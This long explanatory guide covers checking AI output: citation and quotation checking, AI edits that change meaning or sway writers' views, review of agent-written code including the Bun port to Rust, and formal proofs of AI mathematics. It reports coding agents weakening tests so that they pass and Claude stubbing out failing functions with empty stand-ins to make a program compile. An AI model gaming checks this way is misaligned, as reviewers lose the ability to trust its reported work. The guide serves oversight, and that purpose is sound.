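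A full check would not have been prohibitively expensive either. At six minutes each, checking 400 citations would take 40 hours. At $40 an hour, that is $1,600, or about $62 for each bad quotation found. Rosenbaum had events cancelled and a podcast dropped, and had to prepare a corrected edition.

### The checking procedure

The steps below work for any factual text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Their order matters because checking how well a source supports a claim is pointless if the source doesn't exist.

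1. **List the claims.** Go through the text sentence by sentence and write down everything that could be false: numbers, dates, names, quotations, and statements that one thing caused another. A single sentence may contain four claims, and a checker who treats it as one will probably confirm the easiest and move on.

2. **Open each source.** A search snippet is not enough, and neither is a model's summary of the page. Confirm that the author, title and date match the reference. If the claim describes the present, look for something newer.

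3. **Match quotations word for word.** Search the source for four or five distinctive words, then read the surrounding passage to see who is speaking and whether the remark was a joke, a question or a report of someone else's view. If there is no recording or document, ask the person. Rosenbaum did this for the corrected edition, where he confirmed Swisher's words with her by text message.

4. **Ask whether the source supports the claim as worded.** The usual trouble is a claim that is slightly too strong. Look past the abstract of a paper, since even the paper's authors can overstate a result. For example, the abstract of Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gives the scores in AI-written peer reviews as a full point higher on average than those in human ones. In the results section the averages are 4.43 and 4.13, which is a difference of 0.3.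 A writer who repeated the abstract would have cited a real paper, accurately, for something its own data contradict.

5. **Search for copied passages.** Put a distinctive sentence from each paragraph into a search engine, in quotation marks. Similarity software can cover more of the text. For a book review, it also makes sense to read the other reviews of the same book, since a model may change enough words to defeat an exact search.

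6. **Record what you checked.** For each claim, note the source, the page or timestamp, the date, the checker's name and the outcome. Note the version of the text as well. If anyone edits a sentence afterwards, the checker has to look at it again.

Writers can do much of this checking as they work. Ethics Press expects authors to check every reference and quotation against its source before they submit, and advises them to keep their notes and drafts. It does not accept references or quotations produced by AI. It also argues that checking matters more than disclosure, because an unverified AI-assisted reference is as much of a problem when the author discloses it as when the author does not. Rosenbaum disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in his acknowledgments, but this did not correct any of the quotations.

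An editor can save time by asking the writer to submit the list from step 1 with the manuscript, including a page number or timestamp for every claim. The editor then needs to check only a sample, and writers can spot weak points themselves when they can't fill in an entry.

### The procedure on an invented paragraph

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for a local newsletter. The town, the people and the sources are all fictional.

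> Visits to Port Ellery's library fell by 40% in 2024, after the council cut its budget, according to the library's annual report. "We are losing a generation of readers," head librarian Ana Corrie told the *Ellery Courier*. A 2021 study by Hale and Moreno found that reading groups reduce loneliness. The reading room, once the warmest place in town, smells of damp carpet and old radiators. The library now opens five days a week.

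Nothing in it looks suspicious. The checker lists the claims and works through them.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits fell by 40% in 2024 | The annual report has loans falling by 40% and visits by 14% | Unsupported claim | Correct the figures |
| The fall followed a budget cut | True, but the building also closed for four months of repairs that year | Unsupported claim, because "after" implies a cause | Mention the closure |
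| "We are losing a generation of readers" | In the *Courier*, Corrie's words are "We risk losing a generation of readers" | Altered quotation | Restore her words |
| Hale and Moreno (2021) | The journal exists, but a different article occupies those pages, and no catalogue lists the study | Fabricated source | Delete the sentence |
| The description of the reading room | The same sentence appears in a resident's blog from 2023 | Unattributed copying | Credit the blog or cut the sentence |
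| Open five days a week | The library has opened three days a week since March 2026 | Outdated fact | Update |

The corrected version is shorter and less dramatic:

> Loans from Port Ellery's library fell by 40% in 2024 and visits by 14%, according to its annual report. The council had cut the library's budget, and the building closed for four months of repairs. "We risk losing a generation of readers," head librarian Ana Corrie told the *Ellery Courier*. The library has opened three days a week since March 2026.

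The altered quotation changes only one word, but that turns Corrie's warning into a statement that the loss is already happening. A checker who looked only for the gist would have missed the change. Its entry in the record might read: "Corrie quotation, *Courier*, 8 May 2025, p. 3, checked 5 October by J.T. against draft 4, wording corrected."

Deleting the Hale and Moreno sentence is also safer than asking the model for a better reference. Reading groups may well reduce loneliness, and a real study may exist, but someone who starts with the conclusion and then looks for a citation is likely to find a source that only roughly fits.

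### When an edit changes the meaning

A text can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent its author. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this by watching people write with a model and by having models edit finished essays.

In the user study, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 people, chosen at random, had access to a model (GPT-4o mini), and the other 45 did not. About half of the 55 either ignored the model or mostly used it for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. The rest had it generate much of the text. The share of neutral essays, which took neither side, was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

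Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. An author's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an edited text still sounds like the author.

The figure for neutral essays is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness might be more likely both to let the model do the writing and to end up with a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid that problem, and would probably show a smaller difference. The stance ratings also came from another language model.

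The editing test has a better comparison, between a model's revision of each essay and the student's own. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student received an expert's feedback on a first draft and then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three models.

They measured the change partly with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content are close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and in largely the same direction, which also made the essays more alike. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary than the students did. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, replacing "I" and "we" with impersonal prose.

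Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but their numbers support a narrower claim. Models given only the grammar instruction moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. When the models also received the expert's feedback, two of them moved the essays roughly three times as far, by 0.033 and 0.042. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so it conflicted with the grammar instruction, and some of the extra movement may come from the models following the expert's advice.

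The test of "minimal" edits has a similar flaw. The paper describes them as making only necessary corrections, but the models were told to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so it isn't surprising that they rewrote the essays. Embeddings also change with style and word choice, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed.

These results suggest that editors who want a light edit should ask for one explicitly, list what the model may change, and leave comments about the argument out of the instructions. They should still check the result, because a small movement can hide a serious change, as one of the paper's examples shows.

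### Comparing the versions

In that example, a student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku edited the passage under the grammar instruction. The changes are easy to see when the two versions stand next to each other:

| Student's draft | Edited version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | A claim about costs that is not in this passage of the draft |
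| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The comparison is the other way round |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready", followed by a condition | The doubt has gone, and the cars will be welcome once they are efficient |

None of these changes corrects grammar. The second also breaks the argument, since the passage now favours the benefits and then concludes that the country isn't ready. Someone who read only the edited version might notice the contradiction and wrongly resolve it by changing the conclusion.

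Comparing versions takes little preparation. The editor saves a copy before the model touches the text and then uses the word processor's compare function, which marks every insertion and deletion. Most of the marks will be harmless. The ones to read first are changes to:

- negations and comparisons ("not", "less", "outweigh")
- words that express doubt or limit a claim ("perhaps", "some", "in this sample")
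- numbers, names and dates
- who did what to whom, and whether one thing caused another
- the sentence that states the conclusion
- anything inside quotation marks.

A short script can extract every quoted passage from the last version that a person checked and search for each one in the final text. Any passage it can't find has changed or disappeared. If AI did alter correct quotations in Rosenbaum's book, this test would have flagged them within seconds, even among 4,000 tracked changes. It can't detect quotations that were false from the start, so someone has to check the quotations against their sources first.

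The compare function is little help after a heavy rewrite, because it marks nearly everything as changed. In that case the editor can write a one-line summary of each paragraph in both versions and compare the two lists. Asking the model for numbered suggestions instead of a new draft is usually easier. The writer then accepts or rejects each one, and the original stays intact.

### When the writer's own view shifts

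All of this depends on the writer recognising a change of meaning and objecting to it, which experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest doesn't always happen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. Independent judges found that posts written with the assistant leaned towards its side, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards did too.

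That survey is important because someone can submit a neutral essay without becoming neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the stance of the essays, while Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they thought. Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so the difference can't be explained by undecided people choosing to rely on the assistant.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar result in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased completions of their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards its position. Most didn't notice the bias. Their attitudes shifted more than those of people who read similar suggestions as fixed text, so exposure to the arguments does not fully explain the effect. Warning people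 about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

These assistants were deliberately biased, which makes them a harsher test than an ordinary editing tool. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the shift lasts. But the results make it harder to rely on the usual safeguard of asking authors to confirm that an edited text still reflects their view, because an author whose view has shifted with the text will sincerely confirm it.

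Before opening the assistant, the writer can write two or three sentences on what the piece will argue, how confident they are, and what would change their mind. A record made beforehand is harder for the assistant to influence. The editor then compares the final text with that note. If the conclusion has changed, the writer should be able to identify the fact or argument that changed it. If they can't, the earlier conclusion should go back in until they can.

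## Reviewing machine-written code

Unlike prose, code can be checked by running it. An automated test runs part of a program, compares the result with an expected value and fails if the two differ. A good set of tests catches many mistakes within minutes. But each test covers only a case that its author thought of, and a coding agent often writes the tests as well as the code.

### How code can pass its tests and still be wrong

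Suppose a shop's developers ask an agent to let customers download their past invoices. The agent submits a pull request that passes all the tests, but the change could still contain every fault in this table.

| Fault | In this pull request | Why the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intent | Customers can download only their latest invoice | The test customer has just one |
| Duplicated function | A new function rounds sales tax, although the shop already has one that rounds it differently | Nothing compares the two functions |
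| Security flaw | Changing the number in the web address opens another customer's invoice | No test logs in as the wrong customer |
| Invented package | The code imports a PDF package that nobody has published | The tests use a stand-in for the package |
| Weakened test | The code gives a total of $19.99 where an old test expected $19.98, so the agent changed the test to accept any positive number | The test no longer checks the total |

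A model can invent a package just as it can invent a source. If the package doesn't exist, the program fails when it tries to load the package, so the mistake is obvious. The danger is greater if an attacker has published malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, because the package then installs without an error.

An agent told to make tests pass may weaken the tests instead of fixing the code, since either will make them pass. Other automatic checks carry the same risk. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that when an engineer asked Claude to get a large program to compile, it replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The program got closer to compiling, but those functions no longer did anything.

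### What maintainers think of code that passes

Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score models' fixes for real issues in open-source software. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

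The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After adjusting for how often maintainers reject human work, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 35 points.

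Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but it also favors them because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The changes were also small (the human ones averaged about 17 lines), and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may well do better. Still, the result is a good reason to review code that passes its tests before accepting it.

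### Defects and security flaws

Published defect rates for AI-written code are easy to find but hard to interpret. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, says that about 45% of AI-generated code contains security flaws. He also says that, compared with human code, logic errors are 1.75 times as common and cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, are 2.74 times as common. He doesn't explain how these figures were measured.

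The 45% figure has no human comparison, and it could refer to files, programs or answers to test questions. The ratios compare machine-written code with human-written code but don't give the rate of flaws in the human-written code. If one human-written change in 1,000 contained a scripting flaw, 2.74 times as many would still be fewer than three in 1,000. None of these figures is reliable enough to use as the chance of an error when deciding whether a check is worthwhile, so a team would do better to use its own incident records.

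Osmani also reports that incidents per pull request have risen by about 24%, a figure with the same weakness. If it is right, a company that merged three times as many pull requests would have 3.7 times as many incidents.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment tested an assistant that helps a programmer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that submit their own pull requests. Still, the participants' misplaced confidence suggests that an author's assurance that code is safe may be less reliable when AI helped to write it.

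Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners and asked what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human-written ones. Of the 225 who answered, 158 said the AI-written ones were harder. Of those, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29% code that looks right but isn't, 27% needless complexity or duplication, 16% weak or misleading tests and explanations, and 9% security and compliance.

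These figures show the share of people who raised each problem, not how often it occurs. The question also assumed that approval was harder. Security may rank low partly because reviewers don't know about the flaws they miss. The answers are more useful as a guide to where reviewers struggle. Duplication, for instance, is hard to spot in a pull request because the review page shows the changed files, and the existing function that does the same job is elsewhere.

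### How much human review agents' code gets

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests they examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The pull requests came from open-source GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

Of the 12,975 pull requests that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone 1,316, and both together 4,034. The paper's text lists the share reviewed by both as 40.34%, but the correct figure is 31%, as in its table. People visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the agent pull requests.

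People may have read some of the pull requests in the 61.4% counted as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues put every pull request without comments in that group, including those approved silently, and they couldn't see whether someone had read the code and left no trace.

To find out whether agents' work gets less attention than people's, they compared both kinds within the same projects:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
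|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With a person visibly taking part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed by people alone, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that instruct an agent | 26% | 2% |

The gap in human participation almost disappears. In the remaining projects, 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review, so the headline figure depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. In some of these projects, one person may run the agent and merge its work.

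People behave differently in the reviews, though. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work are instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a failing check. Someone who writes that may have studied the code or only seen a red warning. The other comments include "thanks" and "looks good to me" as well as detailed criticism, so they don't show how carefully people read the code either.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that seems more reassuring. In its sample of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, while the share for human-written ones was steady at about 14%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61.4%, which also covers pull requests that nobody merged. At the company that He and colleagues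 studied, by contrast, human review became less common as output grew.

The trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it could be seen as its reviewer, or as the author of a change that nobody independent has seen. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

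Whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer can reverse the comparison with human-written code. Suppose, hypothetically, that a colleague reviews 45 of 100 agent pull requests, only the developer who invoked the agent checks another 40, and nobody checks the remaining 15. Suppose also that a colleague reviews 65 of 100 human-written pull requests. The agents' work then gets more independent review than the human-written work if the developer counts (85 against 65), but less if the developer doesn't (45 against 65).

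The stricter definition is usually right for oversight. The developer wrote the instruction, and if they left something out, they are likely to miss it in the result too. Their check is still useful, and teams should record it as an author's check.

A rise in the number of reviews can also hide a fall in their depth. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. A project can start reviewing every agent pull request while each reviewer reads less of each one.

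### Why reviews become shallow

To explain these conflicting results, Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners write about code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used language models to filter them and label a random sample of 3,100, then built a theory from the labels largely by hand. The theory has 26 factors, such as review depth and code quality, and 67 relationships between them.

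Several factors lead to shallow reviews of machine-written code. A reviewer with more pull requests to clear gives each one less attention and eventually loses the motivation to review them well. Clean, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less suspicious. There may also be no human author who can explain why the code works the way it does, so the reviewer has to work that out, which is slow and tiring.

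A reviewer who skims a change doesn't learn how that part of the program works, which adds to comprehension debt. The next change to the same code is then harder to judge and more tempting to skim.

The theory also covers practitioners' disagreements about whether fully automated review improves quality and whether review rules slow teams down. Whether the rules slow teams down seems to depend on whether a person must approve every change or, as with risk tiers, only the risky ones.

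All of this is informed opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call their theory a proposal for others to test, and acknowledge that some of the documents may be vendors' advocacy or may have been written by machines. A large sample makes it less likely that they missed an important argument, but it can't show that the arguments in it are right.

### What evidence reviewers trust

Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers about what would persuade them to approve a change. Each reviewer answered the same questions about pull requests written by human developers and those written mostly by AI.

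| Respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 53% | 15% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28% | 55% |
| Approve and note the doubt when they can't verify part of a change | 20% | 5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19% | 44% |
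| Stop reviewing when ownership is unclear | 15% | 29% |

Reviewers say they are more likely to run or inspect tests when AI wrote the code (65%, against 52% for human code), but less likely to accept them as sufficient. This makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that wrongly assumes every customer has one invoice will probably write a test with one invoice, which would miss the error.

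Reviewers are also less likely to ask for clarification on machine-written code (50%, against 71% for human code), perhaps because the person who prompted the agent may not know the answer. About a third wanted the submitter to state that they can explain and maintain the change, twice as many as for human code. Only about 13% wanted a named maintenance owner, almost the same share as for human code. Reviewers seem to want someone who understands the change, which naming an owner doesn't guarantee.

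People may behave differently from how they answer a survey. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions to code. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on the decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The survey is therefore better evidence of what submitters should provide than of how strict reviewers are. The experiment suggests that keeping changes simple may improve review more than labelling them as AI-written.

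### What the submitter provides

Osmani proposes a short "PR contract" that authors fill in before asking for a review. It covers what the change does and why, proof that it works, how risky it is and which parts AI wrote, and one or two places where the author wants a person's judgement. Based on the survey, a team should also ask for a statement that the submitter can explain the change, and for a list of the tests that a person has checked. For the invoice example, the result might be:

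> Customers can download any of their own past invoices. I logged in as two customers and confirmed that neither could open the other's invoices (log attached). The change is high risk because invoices contain personal data. An agent wrote the code and most of the tests, and I wrote the access test myself. I can explain and maintain this change. Please look closely at the permission check.

Someone who writes this honestly has already done some of the checking. An agent could also write it, so the reviewer should open the log and occasionally ask the submitter a question about the code.

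Teams also need to limit the size of each change. Osmani mentions that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading it would have taken more than 32 hours. If reviewers at that pace can concentrate for about an hour, 400 lines is a sensible limit. The submitter should plan how to split the work before the agent starts, since Boonstra's team found that a finished change may be hard to split cleanly. Purely mechanical changes can be larger if someone has vetted the rule they follow, as Meta's engineers do.

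### An order for the review

The questions below begin with those whose answers could make the rest of the review pointless. For example, if a change solves the wrong problem, nobody needs to check its variable names. The reviewer should send the change back at the first serious failure.

1. **Intent.** Read the original request before the agent's description, and write down in a sentence what should happen. Then run the program and try it. A description that the agent wrote will match what the agent built, which may not be what anyone asked for. In the invoice example, a customer with three invoices would expose the fault immediately.

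2. **Tests.** Start with existing tests that the change edits, skips or deletes, and ask for a reason for each. Then check whether the new tests can fail. A quick way is to break the code on purpose, for instance by removing the permission check, and run them again. If they still pass, they don't test it.

3. **Design.** Search the whole codebase for functions that already do the same job, using what they do as well as what they might be called. Check that the change is in the right place and does nothing beyond the request. This is also the time to ask whether a colleague could maintain it.

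4. **Security and dependencies.** Trace who can reach the new code and what they can send it. Look up every new package to see whether it exists, who publishes it, how long it has been around and whether the project needs it. Do this before installing anything, because some packages run code during installation (and in that case, before step 1 as well). For code that handles log-ins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, Osmani recommends that a person work out how someone might attack it, in addition to running a security tool.

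5. **Detail.** Read the remaining lines for unusual cases, error handling and clarity. Formatting tools can deal with most matters of style.

If the reviewer still can't verify a critical part, they should block the change or ask for specific evidence. Commenting "not sure about the rounding" does little good if the code goes live anyway.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

One engineer's port of Bun from Zig to Rust shows what can replace this kind of reading when a change is far too large for it. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory management mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

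In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at the public price. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,500 hours to read it, which is well over a year of full-time work. Sumner relied on several other checks:

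| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's existing tests, with over a million assertions on each main platform | Bun behaved as expected in the tested cases | Behaviour that no test covered |
| Rust's compiler | The code was free of the memory errors that the compiler detects | Faulty logic, or memory errors in code marked "unsafe", which escapes some of its checks |
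| A trial run on three of the 1,448 files | The instructions worked on those files | Problems of scale, such as agents undoing each other's work |
| Two AI reviewers for each change, without access to the writer's reasoning | Many faults that looked plausible and compiled | Correlated errors, since the writer and reviewers were all Claude |
| Sumner's own reading of Zig and Rust code side by side | Whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies | Faults in the parts he didn't read |

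The tests were unusually useful because they were written in TypeScript, so the switch from Zig to Rust didn't affect them. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any to make the port pass, and he checked that they were really running before he merged it.

Sumner also corrected the process that produced the faults. Claude had replaced broken functions with empty ones and written long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Unlike a manual fix to one function, a rule like this applies to every later change.

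Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). The team has fixed them all. Many came from code that looks almost the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both updated a list and checked the result. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users get, so the feature worked for developers and failed in some cases for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines would probably have approved the Rust code unless they knew about this difference.

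Another regression would have been easier to find. A setting that should have been 2,048 was 64, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded. The comment above the setting marked it as a stand-in to replace later. A text search for words like "stand-in", "placeholder" and "for now" would have found it, and anyone merging a large machine-written change should run one.

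The 19 regressions are only the ones found so far. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated input. After 100 billion runs, the testing had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. Some of those faults may have been in the Zig version too, since a faithful translation copies old mistakes. At least one of the regressions involved an old counting error that the port had carried over.

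Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and that memory use in a test of 2,000 builds fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. However, this is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Willison (2026) independently confirmed one part of it by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program. This shows that the port is in wide use, but not how many faults remain.

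Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate steps. He merged the port when he was confident enough to commit to it, but Bun's users first got it as a test version. He says the team finds the new code easy to follow because it closely mirrors the old. If so, the port may have added little comprehension debt, though a freer rewrite could have added a lot.

Bun already had a working version and a huge set of tests that defined what the new version should do. Most work that people give to agents has neither. For a new feature, someone has to decide what the correct results are before any test can check them. If an agent decides this, a person needs to review the decision before relying on the tests.

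## Using software and AI systems to check AI output

Sumner relied on a compiler, a large set of tests and AI reviewers because nobody could read a million lines of code. These checks differ in how much passing them proves. The table ranks the common ones, strongest first.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant, which checks every step of an argument written in a formal language | The formal statement follows from the axioms, in every case it covers | Whether anyone meant that statement, and whether it is new or important |
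| Type checker, which confirms that code never uses one kind of value where another belongs | A whole class of mistakes is absent from every run of the program | Faulty logic |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results in the tested cases | All other cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Link and quotation matching | The page exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the source supports the claim |
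| AI reviewer | A model reported no fault | Whether the model is right |

Stronger checks apply to fewer kinds of work. A proof assistant can't check a book review, for example, but an AI reviewer can comment on any kind of work. It makes sense to run the strong checks first, because a script that searches for a quotation costs less to run than a model, checks every quotation the same way and doesn't rely on guesswork.

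An AI reviewer is also more useful when a stronger check can confirm its findings. If it suspects that one customer can open another's invoices, it should write a test that tries to open them as the wrong customer, because a failing test is much better evidence than reasoning alone.

### Formally checked and unformalised mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it also published versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. These cover about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel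 mathematical proofs*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a faithful formalisation of that argument would have exposed the error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs and corrected claims among the changes.

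OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an audit could find the error within a day, OpenAI could have run that audit before publishing.

Three withdrawals out of 722 don't measure the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 families are in this group. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of interest,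 only one with a Lean proof.

Readers with limited time should start with unformalised results that other manuscripts use, because one error there can bring down several papers.

An AI reviewer isn't enough on its own. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result. The output described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That assessment of the proof could be wrong, as could a favorable one.

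### How a checked proof can prove the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is right.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. A programmer writes the claim as "balance minus withdrawal is at least zero" and uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The claim is therefore true of every withdrawal, however large, and Lean accepts a one-line proof that does not rule out overdrafts.

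In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such problems in about 10,000 statements from five widely used collections of formal mathematics and their variants. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, it also produced a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that nothing can satisfy the assumptions. Other statements left out a condition or covered only half of the original question. The counts don't give an error rate because the variants overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

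Even a typo can change the problem that a proof solves. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, a reader noticed that a formal problem in an OpenAI announcement had an "f" where it needed a "g". OpenAI's side agreed that the typo made the problem much easier and that the proof was still valid for the problem as written.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements whose maintainers have fixed 291 mistranslations. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. More than a third of the statements support or test the definitions, for example by confirming that a new definition gives the right answer in an easy case. The maintainers also regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when a prover proves or disproves a statement, it is usually because of a mistranslation.

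It also helps if the statement was written before the proof. In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof used this collection's existing statement with only technical changes, so nobody could have adjusted the question to suit the answer. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

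AI systems do not reliably catch errors in their own translations. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of formalising part of statistical theory, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The failed proofs were a warning, but there is no warning when a statement is true and weaker than intended, because the proof succeeds. *AI4SLT* therefore recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

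A manuscript can also contain a mistake that its Lean proof doesn't. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT drafted a proof and an automated prover, Aristotle, formalised it. The mathematicians later found a gap in the draft, which confused them because the formal proof was already complete. When they translated the formal proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The theorem was still proved, but anyone who reused the draft's argument would have copied the mistake.

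Formal checks don't show whether a result credits earlier work either. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean certificate, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### What AI reviewers find, and how much of it is noise

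Most work has no formal statement to check, so checkers must rely on tests and opinions. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested on open-source code found 72% of known bugs. A reviewer that flagged every line would find all of them, so detection rates need to be reported with a measure of false alarms.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of these. The researchers analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and counted how many suggested code changes developers adopted.

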